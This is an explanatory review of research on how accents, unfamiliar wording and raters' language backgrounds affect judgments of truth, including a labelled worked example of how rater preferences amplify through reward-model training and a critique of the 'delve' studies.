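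Frumkin and Thompson (2020) showed 90 people one of three videos of an eyewitness testifying in a criminal trial. The witness spoke in Received Pronunciation (the traditional prestige accent of England), a Birmingham accent or Multicultural London English, a variety common among young Londoners. Viewers rated Received Pronunciation above Multicultural London English for accuracy, credibility and prestige. Frumkin and colleagues later summarised the experiment as showing that Received Pronunciation was rated above both regional accents on all three measures. Only about 30 people heard each accent, so the order of the two regional accents is uncertain.

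In British research, people judged mock defendants with standard accents less guilty than those with non-standard ones. In an American study, speakers of African American Vernacular English received poorer ratings and more guilty verdicts than speakers of General American. African American Vernacular English is a dialect with its own grammar, so wording as well as pronunciation could have contributed to that result.

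Most people in Britain can follow a witness from Birmingham or London, so unfamiliarity and effort are unlikely to explain the lower ratings in the British studies. Prestige is a more plausible cause, and it fits the investment game described earlier, in which British players invested slightly more money with partners who had the standard southern accent. But the viewers in the British studies were judging witnesses, who vouch for what they say, and not people reading trivia from a script.

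Kuyucu's thesis, *Lost in Pronunciation*, is unusual in testing prestige, difficulty and standardness together. Kuyucu recruited 137 Turkish adults who described their own speech as close to the Istanbul standard and had them listen to eight short stories about something that had supposedly happened to the speaker the previous summer. Two speakers had standard accents, two had standard accents with a hiss added to the recording, two had Italian accents and two had Eastern Anatolian accents.

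In a pilot study, the two non-standard accents were about equally easy to understand, but listeners rated the Italian accent 4.56 out of 7 for social status and the Eastern Anatolian accent 3.12. They were also more familiar with the Eastern Anatolian accent, correctly placing its speakers 72% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the pilot's three foreign accents. In the main study, Kuyucu gave the speakers typical names, such as Franco and Baran, to make their backgrounds clear.

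Listeners rated speakers with non-standard accents as more truthful than speakers with standard accents, by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, a gap of 6.5%. Whether a speaker's accent was standard predicted these ratings better than the speaker's status or the clarity of the recording.

The thesis attributes the advantage to warmth, but its mediation analysis does not really support this. Standard speakers gained 0.10 points in perceived truthfulness by seeming more competent and lost 0.10 by seeming less warm. These effects cancel out, leaving almost all of the non-standard speakers' advantage unexplained. Each kind of voice also came from only two people, who each appear to have told a single story, so one particularly believable story could have shifted the averages. The thesis also pools the Italians with the Eastern Anatolians, so its results don't show whether the low-status accent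 would have had an advantage by itself.

Kuyucu compares this result with an earlier experiment, run with Mouratidis, in which Turkish listeners found science news less plausible in an Eastern Anatolian accent than in the standard one. The same accent seems to have hurt a speaker reporting science and possibly helped one telling a personal story. Kuyucu suggests that people look for competence when they hear facts and for sincerity when they hear an anecdote. This is a reasonable guess, but neither experiment compared the two kinds of message directly.

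| Accent | Likely familiarity to the listeners | Prestige | Effect on judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American Spanish, heard in Barcelona (Frances and colleagues) | Lower than the local accent | Fairly high | Trivia about equally true |
| Multicultural London English (Frumkin and Thompson) | High in Britain | Low | Witness less accurate and credible |
| Eastern Anatolian Turkish (Kuyucu) | High | Low | Personal stories more truthful (pooled with Italian accents); science news less plausible |
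| Italian-accented Turkish (Kuyucu) | Low | High | Personal stories more truthful (pooled with Eastern Anatolian accents) |

In these studies, unfamiliarity by itself did not measurably reduce speakers' credibility, while low prestige sometimes did, depending on what they were saying. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because researchers tested the unfamiliar, fairly prestigious accents with trivia and the low-prestige ones with testimony, news or stories. Testing trivia read aloud in a stigmatised regional accent would fill this gap, and Frances and colleagues say that less prestigious accents might have given a different result.

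### When the listener is a learner too

Much of the world's English is spoken between people who learned it as a second language, and they may not have the same trouble with foreign accents as native listeners do. Non-native listeners sometimes understand non-native speech as well as native speech, or better. Bent and Bradlow named this the interlanguage speech intelligibility benefit in 2003. Linguists use "interlanguage" to mean a learner's own version of a language.

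Petráž's master's thesis, *Interlanguage Speech Credibility Benefit* (2014), describes features of Czech-accented English that suggest how this could happen. Czech speakers may pronounce "w" as "v", stress the wrong syllable and fail to distinguish the vowels of "bed" and "bad". An American has to work out which word the speaker meant, while a Czech listener who makes the same substitutions expects them. The Czech listener may also miss the fine distinctions that make native speech clear to other native speakers.

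Researchers distinguish a matched benefit, where speaker and listener share a first language, from a mismatched one, where their first languages differ, as when a Pole listens to a Czech. Some count it as a benefit if non-native speech loses less clarity for non-native listeners than for native ones. Stibbard and Lee argued for a stricter standard, under which non-native listeners must understand non-native speech better than native speech. Studies have produced conflicting evidence on whether the benefit exists, even under the looser definition.

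Non-native listeners provide a useful natural experiment for testing the difficulty account. If a Czech accent lowers belief only because it is hard to follow, it should lower belief less, or not at all, among people who follow it easily. Non-native listeners who find the accent easier to understand should therefore also find its speakers more believable.

Podlipský, Šimáčková and Petráž (2016), in *Is there an interlanguage speech credibility benefit?*, looked for this gain in credibility and did not find it. Their two experiments measured how much listeners understood, how easy the speech seemed and how true the statements sounded. The listeners were native speakers, non-native speakers who shared the foreign speakers' first language, and non-native speakers who didn't. Both non-native groups showed the benefit in understanding, but only those who shared the speakers' first language also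 found the foreign accent comparatively easy. Neither non-native group showed a benefit in belief, and they tended to trust the native speakers' statements more.

Listeners who shared a first language with the speakers understood them better and found them easier to listen to, but did not believe them more. The difficulty account does not explain this result. It could explain why listeners in the mismatched group preferred native voices, since the foreign speech may still have felt tiring to them even though they caught the words.

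Still, the same paper partly supports the difficulty account. Native listeners did not doubt foreign-accented statements overall, but they gave higher truth ratings to the accented statements that were easier to understand. Podlipský and colleagues describe this correlation as moderate. It could also mean that clear, confident speakers sound more convincing for reasons unrelated to listening effort.

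The evidence in this area can be thin, as it is in Petráž's thesis, which Podlipský supervised. Four Americans and four Czechs recorded trivia statements, many of them from the 2010 experiment, and Petráž added noise as loud as the speech. In the first experiment, 18 Czech students and three Americans rated how easy the statements were to understand. The Americans found the Czech accent harder to understand than the American one, while the Czechs rated the two about the same. All three Americans had lived in the Czech Republic for years (nearly 14 on average), so they were probably much better at following Czech accents than most Americans.

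For truth ratings, Petráž recruited another 18 Czechs, six Americans and seven people with other first languages, including Polish, Slovenian and Hindi. The thesis reports that the Americans rated Czech-accented statements well below American ones, while the Czechs rated the two about equally. But the Czechs did not believe the Czech speakers significantly more than the Americans did. In the 2016 article, native listeners did not mistrust foreign accents, and non-native listeners leaned towards native speakers. With only six Americans, the difference between the two accounts is not surprising. Neither account reports a clear gain in belief.

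### Native speakers as the model

A larger study of non-native listeners, *Credibility of Native and Non-Native Speakers of English Revisited* (Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl, 2017), found a clearer preference for native voices. Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl played the 2010 trivia statements to 121 students of English at universities in Prague and Łódź. Eighty-two were Czech, and the rest spoke Polish, Russian, Ukrainian, Slovak or Hungarian as a first language. The twelve speakers were three British, three American, three Czech and three other learners (French, Egyptian Arabic and Russian).

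The students heard each statement once. The researchers made two versions of the test, so that a statement read by a native speaker in one was read by a non-native speaker in the other. As in 2010, they told listeners that the speakers were only reading from a list. They also asked them to avoid the middle of the seven-point scale, which discouraged the "don't know" ratings that had weakened the Barcelona experiment.

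Both the Czechs and the other students rated the native speakers' statements as truer. The Czechs did not favour Czech speakers over the other learners, which they should have done if sharing an accent made statements easier to process and therefore more believable.

Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl also looked at the four groups of speakers separately. Listeners believed the British most and the learners least, with the Americans in between. The Americans' ratings did not differ reliably from those of either the British or the Czechs. The gap between native and non-native speakers therefore depended largely on three British voices, two of them from northern England. Like the 2010 analysis, this one did not account for differences between individual speakers, so one especially authoritative reader could have produced part of the effect. Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl call their conclusion tentative.

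They let listeners mark statements they hadn't understood, and excluded those statements, but did not otherwise measure how hard each voice was to follow. Students of English who spend their days with British recordings might find British voices easy, in which case their preference would fit the difficulty account after all. That account would still not explain why Podlipský's matched listeners, who found the foreign accent easier, did not believe it more.

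Prestige offers a simpler explanation of both results. Learners of English treat native speakers as the standard to aim for, and Podlipský and colleagues call native speakers their listeners' "target-language models". Other research on learners is consistent with this, though it concerns opinions of the speaker. Kuyucu describes a study by Yook and Lindemann in which Koreans rated native speakers of English more favourably than Korean-accented ones. Kuyucu also reports that Turkish speakers of English thought people with American accents more competent and more employable than people with Turkish accents, whether or not the researchers presented the speaker as Turkish.

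Prestige might explain the unexpected gap between the British and American voices. Kuyucu cites a study in which learners in Spain rated British speakers higher for status and American speakers higher for solidarity. Czech and Polish students may have similar preferences, although nobody asked these students about them.

Petráž cites an experiment by Dahlbäck in which Swedish listeners rated a Swede speaking English as more knowledgeable than an American. These ratings concern the person, and a Swede might know more than an American about the topic, but the result still makes it unlikely that learners always prefer native voices.

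### From hearing to reading

An effect that depends on pronunciation cannot occur in writing, but readers may still disbelieve a text because it is hard to read or because it reveals that the writer learned the language late. Some readers are also working in a second language, which slows their reading even when the prose is flawless.

Reber and Schwarz found that printing statements in easy-to-read colours can raise truth ratings. Lorenzoni and colleagues found that Italians rated written trivia very slightly truer when they thought a Lithuanian student had said it. In the Barcelona repetition experiment, people read statements they had first heard in either a local or a Latin American accent, and the accent had no reliable effect on their ratings. That experiment tests whether an accent's effect carries over from listening to reading. It does not test the effect of unfamiliar writing, because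 the printed sentences were in ordinary Spanish.

Mistakes in writing can slow a reader down and suggest that the writer is foreign. In 2010 Vignovic and Thompson found that spelling and grammar mistakes in an email made people judge the sender more negatively. Readers judged the mistakes less harshly when they knew that the sender came from another culture, but knowing this did little to help the sender of a curt email. Their lenience toward mistakes resembles what Fairchild and Papafragou found for odd wording.

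In 2020, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues tested whether such mistakes also affect how readers judge a text's content. They asked scholars to rate the scientific quality of abstracts that had the same content but were written in either standard academic English or understandable, non-standard English. Ratings tended to be lower for the non-standard versions, but the result was statistically inconclusive. Rating scientific quality is closer to judging truth than rating a sender's personality is, though a reviewer could reasonably treat careless writing as a sign of careless research.

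Research on second-language readers is even closer to the trivia task, because it measures truth ratings. Nadarevic and colleagues reported in 2018 that the illusory truth effect was less lasting when people read statements in a foreign language. Having seen a claim before may therefore make it seem truer for less time to a second-language reader. The finding does not show that a new statement seems less true just because people read it in a second language.

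None of these experiments tested whether readers mistake the difficulty of unfamiliar wording for a sign of falsehood, which would be the most direct link between accents and text. The results with coloured letters support the general idea, but an odd phrase differs from pale ink because it can change what the reader takes the sentence to mean and gives the reader information about the writer. People who rate chatbot answers would face unfamiliar wording rather than faint print.

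The speech experiments with non-native listeners were not designed to examine vocabulary either. Before recording their statements, Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl asked three Czech speakers of English to mark words they didn't know or couldn't pronounce. The researchers then replaced the difficult words, changing "falcon" to "eagle", for example, and converted gallons to litres. This made sense in a study of pronunciation, because a listener who doesn't know the word "falcon" can't judge a claim about falcons. But such words are much of what makes a text hard for a learner to read.

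A test would need two groups of readers, such as native Czech and native English speakers, who could all read both languages. Researchers would ask each group to rate the truth of unfamiliar trivia in both languages, record reading times and check that everyone had understood the words. If ease of reading made statements seem truer, each group should favour the versions in its own language, and ratings should rise most for the statements read fastest. If English carried special authority, as native English voices seem to for some learners, Czech readers might rate the English versions truer even though they read them more slowly.

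## How raters' language backgrounds could change the data that train chatbots

Whether unfamiliar wording affects a chatbot's training depends partly on who its raters are. When companies and researchers describe their raters, they usually report nationality or country of residence, and seldom the variety of English the raters grew up with.

### Who the raters are

The best-known record of raters' backgrounds concerns InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that directly preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rate its answers, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). Nineteen raters replied to a voluntary, anonymous survey. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives their nationalities as 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American and 5% for each of seven other countries. These percentages fit 18 answers, from four Filipinos,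 four Bangladeshis, three Americans and seven others. If the whole team numbered 40, the Filipino share could have been anything from a tenth to nearly two-thirds.

Later work has sometimes overstated what this table shows. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) says that Filipinos and Bangladeshis make up 50% of OpenAI's crowd workers, but the survey found 44% among those who replied. The survey asked about gender, ethnicity, age and education, but not first language. In a similar optional survey for an earlier OpenAI project, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 30% of raters were Filipino.

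Academic researchers used Prolific to collect PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 chatbots. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), the researchers admitted only people fluent in English and wrote the instructions in English, and 99% of the text was in English. They expected participants to use various forms of English but don't know which ones. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study using the same data, notes that the sample leans towards white, Western and English-speaking people.

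Meta's Community Alignment dataset covers fewer countries in more depth. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform. About two-thirds of the raters' comparisons were in languages other than English.

The chip company NVIDIA has published the most detailed breakdown of raters by country. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, and the mix of countries varied widely with the task. For general questions, about 89% of raters were in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Ireland. For programming questions, about 36% were in those countries, 20% were in India and 15% were in Egypt.

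| Raters | Number | Where they came from or lived | Information about their English |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (InstructGPT) | 40, of whom 19 answered a survey | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17% | No survey question about first language |
| *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* | 1,500 | Lived in 38 countries | Fluency required; varieties unknown |
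| Wang and colleagues, general questions | Part of a pool of over 6,400 | US 57%, Britain 17%, Canada 11% | Country only |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | 34% of comparisons in English |

A rater's country is a poor guide to their first language. A nurse who grew up in Manila and now lives in Texas counts as American in NVIDIA's figures, and an Indian rater may have spoken English at home since birth. The percentages also count raters rather than comparisons, so they don't show how much each group contributed to the dataset. According to Zhang and colleagues' comparison of datasets, 115 raters made the 169,352 comparisons in HH, an English-language dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. That is nearly 1,500 each on average, while PRISM's participants made about 18 each. One prolific rater's taste in wording could therefore influence HH much more than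 PRISM.

Researchers who want to know whether an answer sounds native recruit raters more narrowly. *MENLO* (2025), a dataset covering 47 language varieties, used native speakers of each variety from its own region. *CARE* (2025) used native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, but most were international college students, and five Japanese raters had lived abroad. Even native speakers recruited as raters may therefore use their language somewhat differently from people who have never lived abroad.

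None of these papers reports the make-up of the rater pool for a current commercial chatbot, although Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists, either directly or through vendors. To estimate the influence of raters' English, an outsider would need to know what share of comparisons each language group made, how the company tested raters' English, what it told them about spelling and dialect, and how it combined their ratings when they disagreed.

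### Recruitment and instructions

OpenAI selected InstructGPT's raters on four criteria, which did not include a separate English test. Candidates had to recognise sensitive content, rank answers much as OpenAI's researchers did, write good replies to delicate requests, and say which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to identify. For the rankings, OpenAI used a loose threshold of 75% agreement. Candidates who often disliked wording that the researchers liked would have been less likely to pass, so the pool was probably more uniform than one would expect from its nationalities.

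Other projects also favoured people who wrote polished English. Lodoen and Orchard report that Anthropic chose raters with strong writing skills because it expected them to be better judges. Wang and colleagues required "language fluency" for multilingual work but did not describe a test for it. Their guidelines told raters to explain their scores in complete sentences without spelling or grammatical errors. In OpenAI's survey, 17 of the 19 respondents had at least an undergraduate degree.

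The published guidelines say little about varieties of English. OpenAI asked for clear language and reminded raters that "football" shouldn't automatically mean the American game. NVIDIA's much longer guidelines don't specify whether American, British or Indian usage is correct, but they let raters tick a box for awkward phrasing. Raters must therefore decide whether an expression is awkward or just unfamiliar to them.

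NVIDIA's guidelines limit how much such judgments can matter. Raters were to put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. They were to ignore small grammatical errors except to break a tie between answers that seemed equal. They could also check facts with a search engine, and those who did had little need to rely on which answer felt right.

### Familiar wording

When a meeting is rescheduled to an earlier time, an American might say it was "moved up," a Briton that it was "brought forward," and an Indian that it was "preponed." Each phrase is easiest to understand for people who grew up with it, so raters who mistake ease for correctness may prefer answers in their own variety of English even when others are just as accurate.

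Raters might also prefer familiar wording for a good reason. NVIDIA told raters to generally prefer answers that are easier to understand, so a rater who chooses the familiar wording may be following instructions. The preference is a mistake only if the rater also thinks the wording makes the answer more accurate, or if the answer will go to people who find the other wording easier. Wang and colleagues asked raters for written reasons. About half of these contained words related to correctness, and about half contained words related to clarity. But a rater who mistook clarity for correctness probably wouldn't know it, so the reasons can't show whether this happened.

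A direct test would ask raters with different first languages to choose between versions of an answer that differ only in wording. None of these datasets includes that comparison. The closest result comes from a survey that Zhang and colleagues ran before building their dataset, with 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose one of four answers to each of 20 everyday requests. Three of the answers expressed different values, such as a religious or a secular response to grief. Preferences varied widely within every country, and in all five most people's choices clustered around the balanced middle.

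That survey suggests that nationality only weakly predicts an individual rater's choices. But it tested values, and participants read the answers in their own languages (Indians in Hindi or English), so it doesn't show how people react to unfamiliar English. People in the same country could react more uniformly to a familiar phrase than to a religious sentiment, because most of them went to similar schools and read similar newspapers.

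Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for a test that researchers could adapt, in which ratings count as real preferences only if they stay the same when irrelevant features change, such as the wording of an equivalent item. They found many inconsistent ratings in two datasets, including PRISM. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. They did not group these raters by first language, so the results are evidence only that the choice of raters can change the data considerably.

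To detect a preference for familiar wording, researchers would have to swap the wordings between otherwise identical answers and compare language groups. Asking raters the same question twice would not reveal the preference, because someone who always favours "brought forward" would give the same answer both times. If a group chose its own wording 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons from different people would usually be enough to detect it.

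### School English as a sign of correctness

Raters who learned English at school may also associate formal, grammatical prose with correct answers, because teachers mark down informal English and textbooks contain little of it. They might trust a stiff, essay-like answer more than a conversational one with the same facts. Czech and Polish students of English preferred native speakers, which suggests that learners can find a prestigious variety more authoritative, although those students were judging voices rather than text.

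Lodoen and Orchard argue that chatbots trained on ratings reinforce the idea that one form of language is standard. They write that users may take an answer's wording as a neutral model of correct expression because the answer has no visible author. Their argument is plausible, but they did not measure raters' choices, so it doesn't show that second-language raters prefer formal English more than native speakers do. Native speakers with university degrees may have learned the same preference.

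None of these datasets pairs formal and informal versions of the same answer, so they can't be used to measure such a preference by first language or country. NVIDIA's guidelines would reduce it if raters followed them, because under them the simplicity or complexity of the language should usually have no direct effect on the ranking. But a rater who believes that a formal answer is more accurate will rate it higher for correctness, where the instruction about complexity doesn't apply.

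The multilingual part of NVIDIA's data allows a rough comparison between groups of raters. A different vendor managed its raters, who were more likely than the raters of general, science and programming questions to call one answer slightly better rather than clearly better. On a scale from −3 to 3, the spread of scores was 1.70 for multilingual questions and 2.04 for general ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently or that the multilingual questions were easier. The languages differed too, so this comparison can't show that the raters' backgrounds caused the gap.

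### Mistakes that go unnoticed

Second-language raters may also miss problems that a native speaker might notice at once, such as a slightly misused idiom, a word with an insulting overtone, or a joke where none belongs. They can also be stricter than native speakers about rules they studied, such as when to use "fewer" and "less". Raters' backgrounds may therefore change which mistakes they notice as well as how many.

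This problem differs from a preference for familiar wording because a rater who misses a mistake has no reason to favour either answer and will choose more or less at random. That weakens the preference for the better answer but doesn't create one for the worse. *MENLO*'s recruitment rule reflects the same concern, since the paper treats native quality as tied to the local context. It reports no test of how many errors raters from elsewhere would have missed, and the other datasets don't report error detection by first language. Missing small slips may not matter much, because NVIDIA told raters to overlook most of them, but missing an insulting overtone would matter more.

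### An invented example

Because direct measurements are lacking, a calculation with invented numbers helps show how a slight preference could grow in training. Suppose a chatbot gives two equally accurate answers about the rescheduled meeting. They are identical except that one uses "brought forward" and the other "moved up". Sixty per cent of raters have no preference and choose each answer half the time. The other 40% grew up with "brought forward" and choose it 60% of the time. Its overall win rate is the average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

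0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.54, or 54%.

The company then trains a reward model on these choices. NVIDIA and many others use a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that one answer beats the other. Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, here 0.54/0.46, or about 1.17. The lead of "brought forward" is therefore

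ln(0.54/0.46) ≈ 0.16.

An even split gives odds of 1 and a lead of zero. If "brought forward" had won only 46% of the time, its lead would have been −0.16.

In the next stage, the chatbot learns to give answers that score highly, but the company penalises it for drifting too far from how it originally wrote. Without a penalty, it would use the higher-scoring phrase every time, however small the lead. Suppose it originally used the two phrases equally often, and let *q* be the share of replies that use "brought forward" after training. With a penalty strength of 0.1, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

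0.16 × *q* − 0.1 × [*q* ln(*q*/0.5) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/0.5)].

The first part is the extra reward from using the winning phrase more often. The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new split is from the original. It is zero at an even split and grows as the chatbot favours either phrase. The total is greatest at the point where using the phrase a little more would add as much penalty as reward, which happens when

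*q*/(1 − *q*) = exp(0.16/0.1) ≈ 5.

Here exp is the exponential function, which reverses the logarithm. Odds of 5 to 1 mean that "brought forward" appears in about 83% of replies and "moved up" in 17%. More generally, training multiplies the chatbot's original odds of using a phrase by exp(lead/penalty strength). Dividing by a penalty strength of 0.1 multiplies the lead by ten, so a preference barely visible in the ratings can become obvious in the answers.

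Now suppose that the 40% consists of two groups of equal size. One group chooses "brought forward" 60% of the time, and the other chooses "moved up" 60% of the time. The win rate for "brought forward" becomes

0.60 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.50.

The lead is ln(0.50/0.50) = 0, so the chatbot keeps its even split. As many raters respond to familiarity as before, but their preferences cancel out. If one group of raters outnumbers the other, the result falls in between.

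| Raters who lean towards "brought forward" | Raters who lean towards "moved up" | Win rate of "brought forward" | Lead | Share of replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 54% | 0.16 | 83% |
| 30% | 10% | 52% | 0.08 | 69% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

Raters' nationalities alone therefore give little information about how a pool will affect the data. The effect of having 40% of raters from countries that use British spelling would depend heavily on whether another 40% came from countries that use American spelling.

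### What the example leaves out

Real answers are seldom equally good. If one answer is clearly more accurate and wins 75% of comparisons, its lead is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10, nearly seven times the lead from familiar wording. Familiarity is therefore likely to matter most when raters have little else to judge by. Missed errors also shrink a more accurate answer's lead. If half the raters choose that answer 80% of the time and the other half miss the other answer's error and choose at random, the win rate falls from 80% to 65%, and the lead from 1.39 to 0.62.

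Raters also have more than two choices. OpenAI encouraged its raters to record ties when answers seemed equally good, and NVIDIA told its raters to lean slightly towards the shorter of two tied answers. When training its reward models, NVIDIA also left out pairs whose combined score was zero. These rules would remove many of the comparisons that wording might otherwise decide, but any slight preferences that raters still recorded would remain in the data.

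Combining several ratings has the opposite effect. NVIDIA collected three to five ratings for each pair and kept the three that agreed most closely. In a simplified version with three raters and a majority vote, a phrase that each rater chooses 54% of the time wins the vote 56% of the time. With the same penalty, it would appear in about 92% of replies. Majority voting reduces random error, but it also strengthens any preference that raters share.

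The example assumes that the chatbot starts out using both phrases equally often. If it had used "brought forward" only 1% of the time, the same training would raise that to about 5%. Raters would also rarely have seen the phrase, so they would have had few chances to choose it. Zhang and colleagues found this problem with values. When they asked 21 models for four answers to the same request, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no answer expressing traditional values, or none emphasizing security.

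A reward model must also learn about wording from many different answers, not from one pair that everybody rates. A 54% win rate would fall outside the range that chance usually produces only after roughly 600 comparisons. A common difference, such as "colour" or "color", could easily appear in that many comparisons in a large dataset, but a rare idiom might not. The model could also learn a broader pattern than the raters intended, such as giving higher scores to British-sounding prose in general.

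The formula gives the final split that training would reach if it worked perfectly. With the penalty of 0.01 that Wang and colleagues used, the odds in this example would be about nine million to one in favour of "brought forward". But they trained for at most one pass through their prompts, and their reward scores may not have been on the same scale as those in the example. The 83% therefore shows how a lead can grow under one assumed penalty and does not predict what a real chatbot would do.

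Finally, a lead of zero doesn't mean that everyone is equally well served. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of how developers use human feedback, notes that a single function may not capture people's differing opinions. In the balanced pool, British and American users would each get the phrase they find less natural half the time. The lead would also return if the company later recruited mostly in countries that say "brought forward", even if no rater's preferences changed.

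## Whether raters' English can be seen in chatbot output

The best-known claim that training has turned raters' slight preference into an obvious habit in a chatbot concerns the word "delve". In April 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested in *The Guardian* that chatbots overuse such words because companies hire raters in African countries such as Nigeria, where people use them in business English. Willison (2024), who summarised the theory on his blog, wrote that "delve" was appearing in articles on the medical research site PubMed 10 to 100 times as often as a few years earlier.

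Hern's explanation works only if four things are true: many raters came from places like Nigeria, people there use "delve" more than people elsewhere, the raters tended to choose answers containing the word, and training turned those choices into overuse.

### Where the raters lived

Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups among the raters who answered OpenAI's survey for InstructGPT. OpenAI does not appear to have published a similar breakdown for ChatGPT's raters. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers to make ChatGPT less toxic, but that work may not have involved choosing between answers.

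There is slightly more evidence about Meta's Llama models. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, infers that Nigerians rated answers for Llama 2. Meta probably bought ratings from the contractor Scale AI, whose platform Remotasks operated in Nigeria until some time between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Chooi notes that Meta later bought 49% of Scale AI, but that is weak evidence about who supplied Meta's ratings in 2023.

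Company records of raters' countries may also be wrong. According to the African technology site Techsoma, several rating platforms are closed to most Nigerians, and workers in several African countries use WhatsApp groups to buy accounts registered in the United States, Canada or the Philippines. Some raters recorded as American or Filipino may therefore be Nigerian.

### How common "delve" is in Nigeria

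In 2024 the investor Paul Graham complained on X about a cold pitch that used "delve", and many of the people who objected were Nigerian. The blogger ayjay (2025), in *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?*, quotes an article which says that Nigerians ordinarily use a more elevated style of English, in which "delve" is not unusual. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) criticises people who treat the word as a Nigerian contamination of English, and notes that it was well established in Nigeria before chatbots existed. The replies to Graham are good evidence that Nigerians use "delve" without a chatbot's help, but they can't reliably show how often, because people who never use the word had little reason to reply.

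Researchers who counted "delve" in collections of text have reached different conclusions. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including forms of "delve", that had spiked in PubMed abstracts for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. They looked for these words in the International Corpus of English, which holds about a million words for most national varieties, and found no variety in which the words were especially common.

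Chooi counted pairs of neighbouring words that included "delve" or a form such as "delves" in the written part of the same corpus for Nigeria and in a much larger sample of American English. Chooi also counted them in text generated by two Llama models before and after post-training, the stage in which a company turns a model that only continues text into a chatbot.

| Text | Pairs with "delve" | All pairs | Per million |
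|---|---|---|---|
| Written Nigerian English | 5 | 400,782 | 12.5 |
| American English | 22 | 7,004,385 | 3.1 |
| Llama 2 before post-training | 1 | 256,597 | 3.9 |
| Llama 2 after post-training | 7 | 223,695 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1 before post-training | 2 | 243,634 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 after post-training | 12 | 243,718 | 49.2 |

The Nigerian rate is four times the American one, but it is based on five word pairs. A word in the middle of a sentence is counted in two pairs, one with the word before it and one with the word after, so five pairs may come from only three uses. One Nigerian author who liked the word could explain the whole gap.

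Even the higher Nigerian rate is far below ChatGPT's. When Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 write 9,953 medical abstracts, it used "delves" 183 times per million words, nearly 15 times the Nigerian figure for all forms that contain "delve". Abstracts differ from general writing, so the comparison is rough. But if Nigerian raters are the source, something must have magnified their own frequency of use.

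The article that ayjay quotes suggests that Nigerian English could also reach chatbots through the web pages on which companies first train their models. Juzek and Ward found little support for this. "Delves" appeared between 0.3 and 3.2 times per million words in PubMed and arXiv abstracts, Wikipedia and a collection of mostly news text. The two Llama models also rarely used "delve" before post-training, although web text should already have had its full effect by then. Juzek and Ward still suspect that training text has some influence, since nobody outside the companies knows exactly what it contains.

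### Whether raters prefer the overused words

In Juzek and Ward's first experiment on raters' preferences, 201 participants in India chose between two versions of medical abstracts rewritten by ChatGPT. One version had at least three of the 21 overused words and the other had none. In half of the 30 test pairs, the version with the overused words had "delve" in its opening sentence, and participants chose the other version in about 58% of those comparisons (p = 0.023). In the remaining pairs they slightly preferred the version with the overused words, but the difference was not reliable.

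Juzek and Ward suspect that participants had already learned to associate "delve" with chatbots. Forcing ChatGPT to insert particular words may also have made those abstracts worse. The experiment collected only 607 ratings of the test pairs, so it could easily have missed a small preference. Its participants were also Indian, not African. It still shows that raters will not necessarily reward "delve" once they recognise it.

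The follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), avoided inserting words. Juzek and Ward had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before post-training and one from after, continue thousands of medical abstracts, and compared how often each version used each word. They took the words whose use had risen most as candidates for words that raters might like. They then had the later version write 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of notes. From these they picked 30 pairs of about the same length, with many of the candidate words in one abstract and few in the other.

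They recruited 400 people from countries in Africa (90%) and Southeast Asia (10%) where English is an official or widely used language, and asked which abstract in each pair they preferred overall. They excluded 187 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the abstract with more of the candidate words 52.4% of the time. If each rating were an independent coin flip, a result this far from 50% would occur less than 1% of the time.

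The ratings were not independent, however, because each participant rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward report that a second analysis, which allowed for differences between participants and between pairs, confirmed the preference. But the test statistic they give, 33.2, tests whether 52.4% differs from zero, when it should test the difference from 50%. The same figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points and a 95% interval from about 49.3% to 55.5%. Because this interval includes 50%, which would mean no preference, the experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears.

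It also cannot show that African raters have distinctive tastes, because it had no comparison group from elsewhere, and Americans might have chosen the same abstracts. Juzek and Ward removed every abstract containing "delve" or the other best-known chatbot words, to avoid the backlash against them, so the experiment does not test "delve", the word that started the argument.

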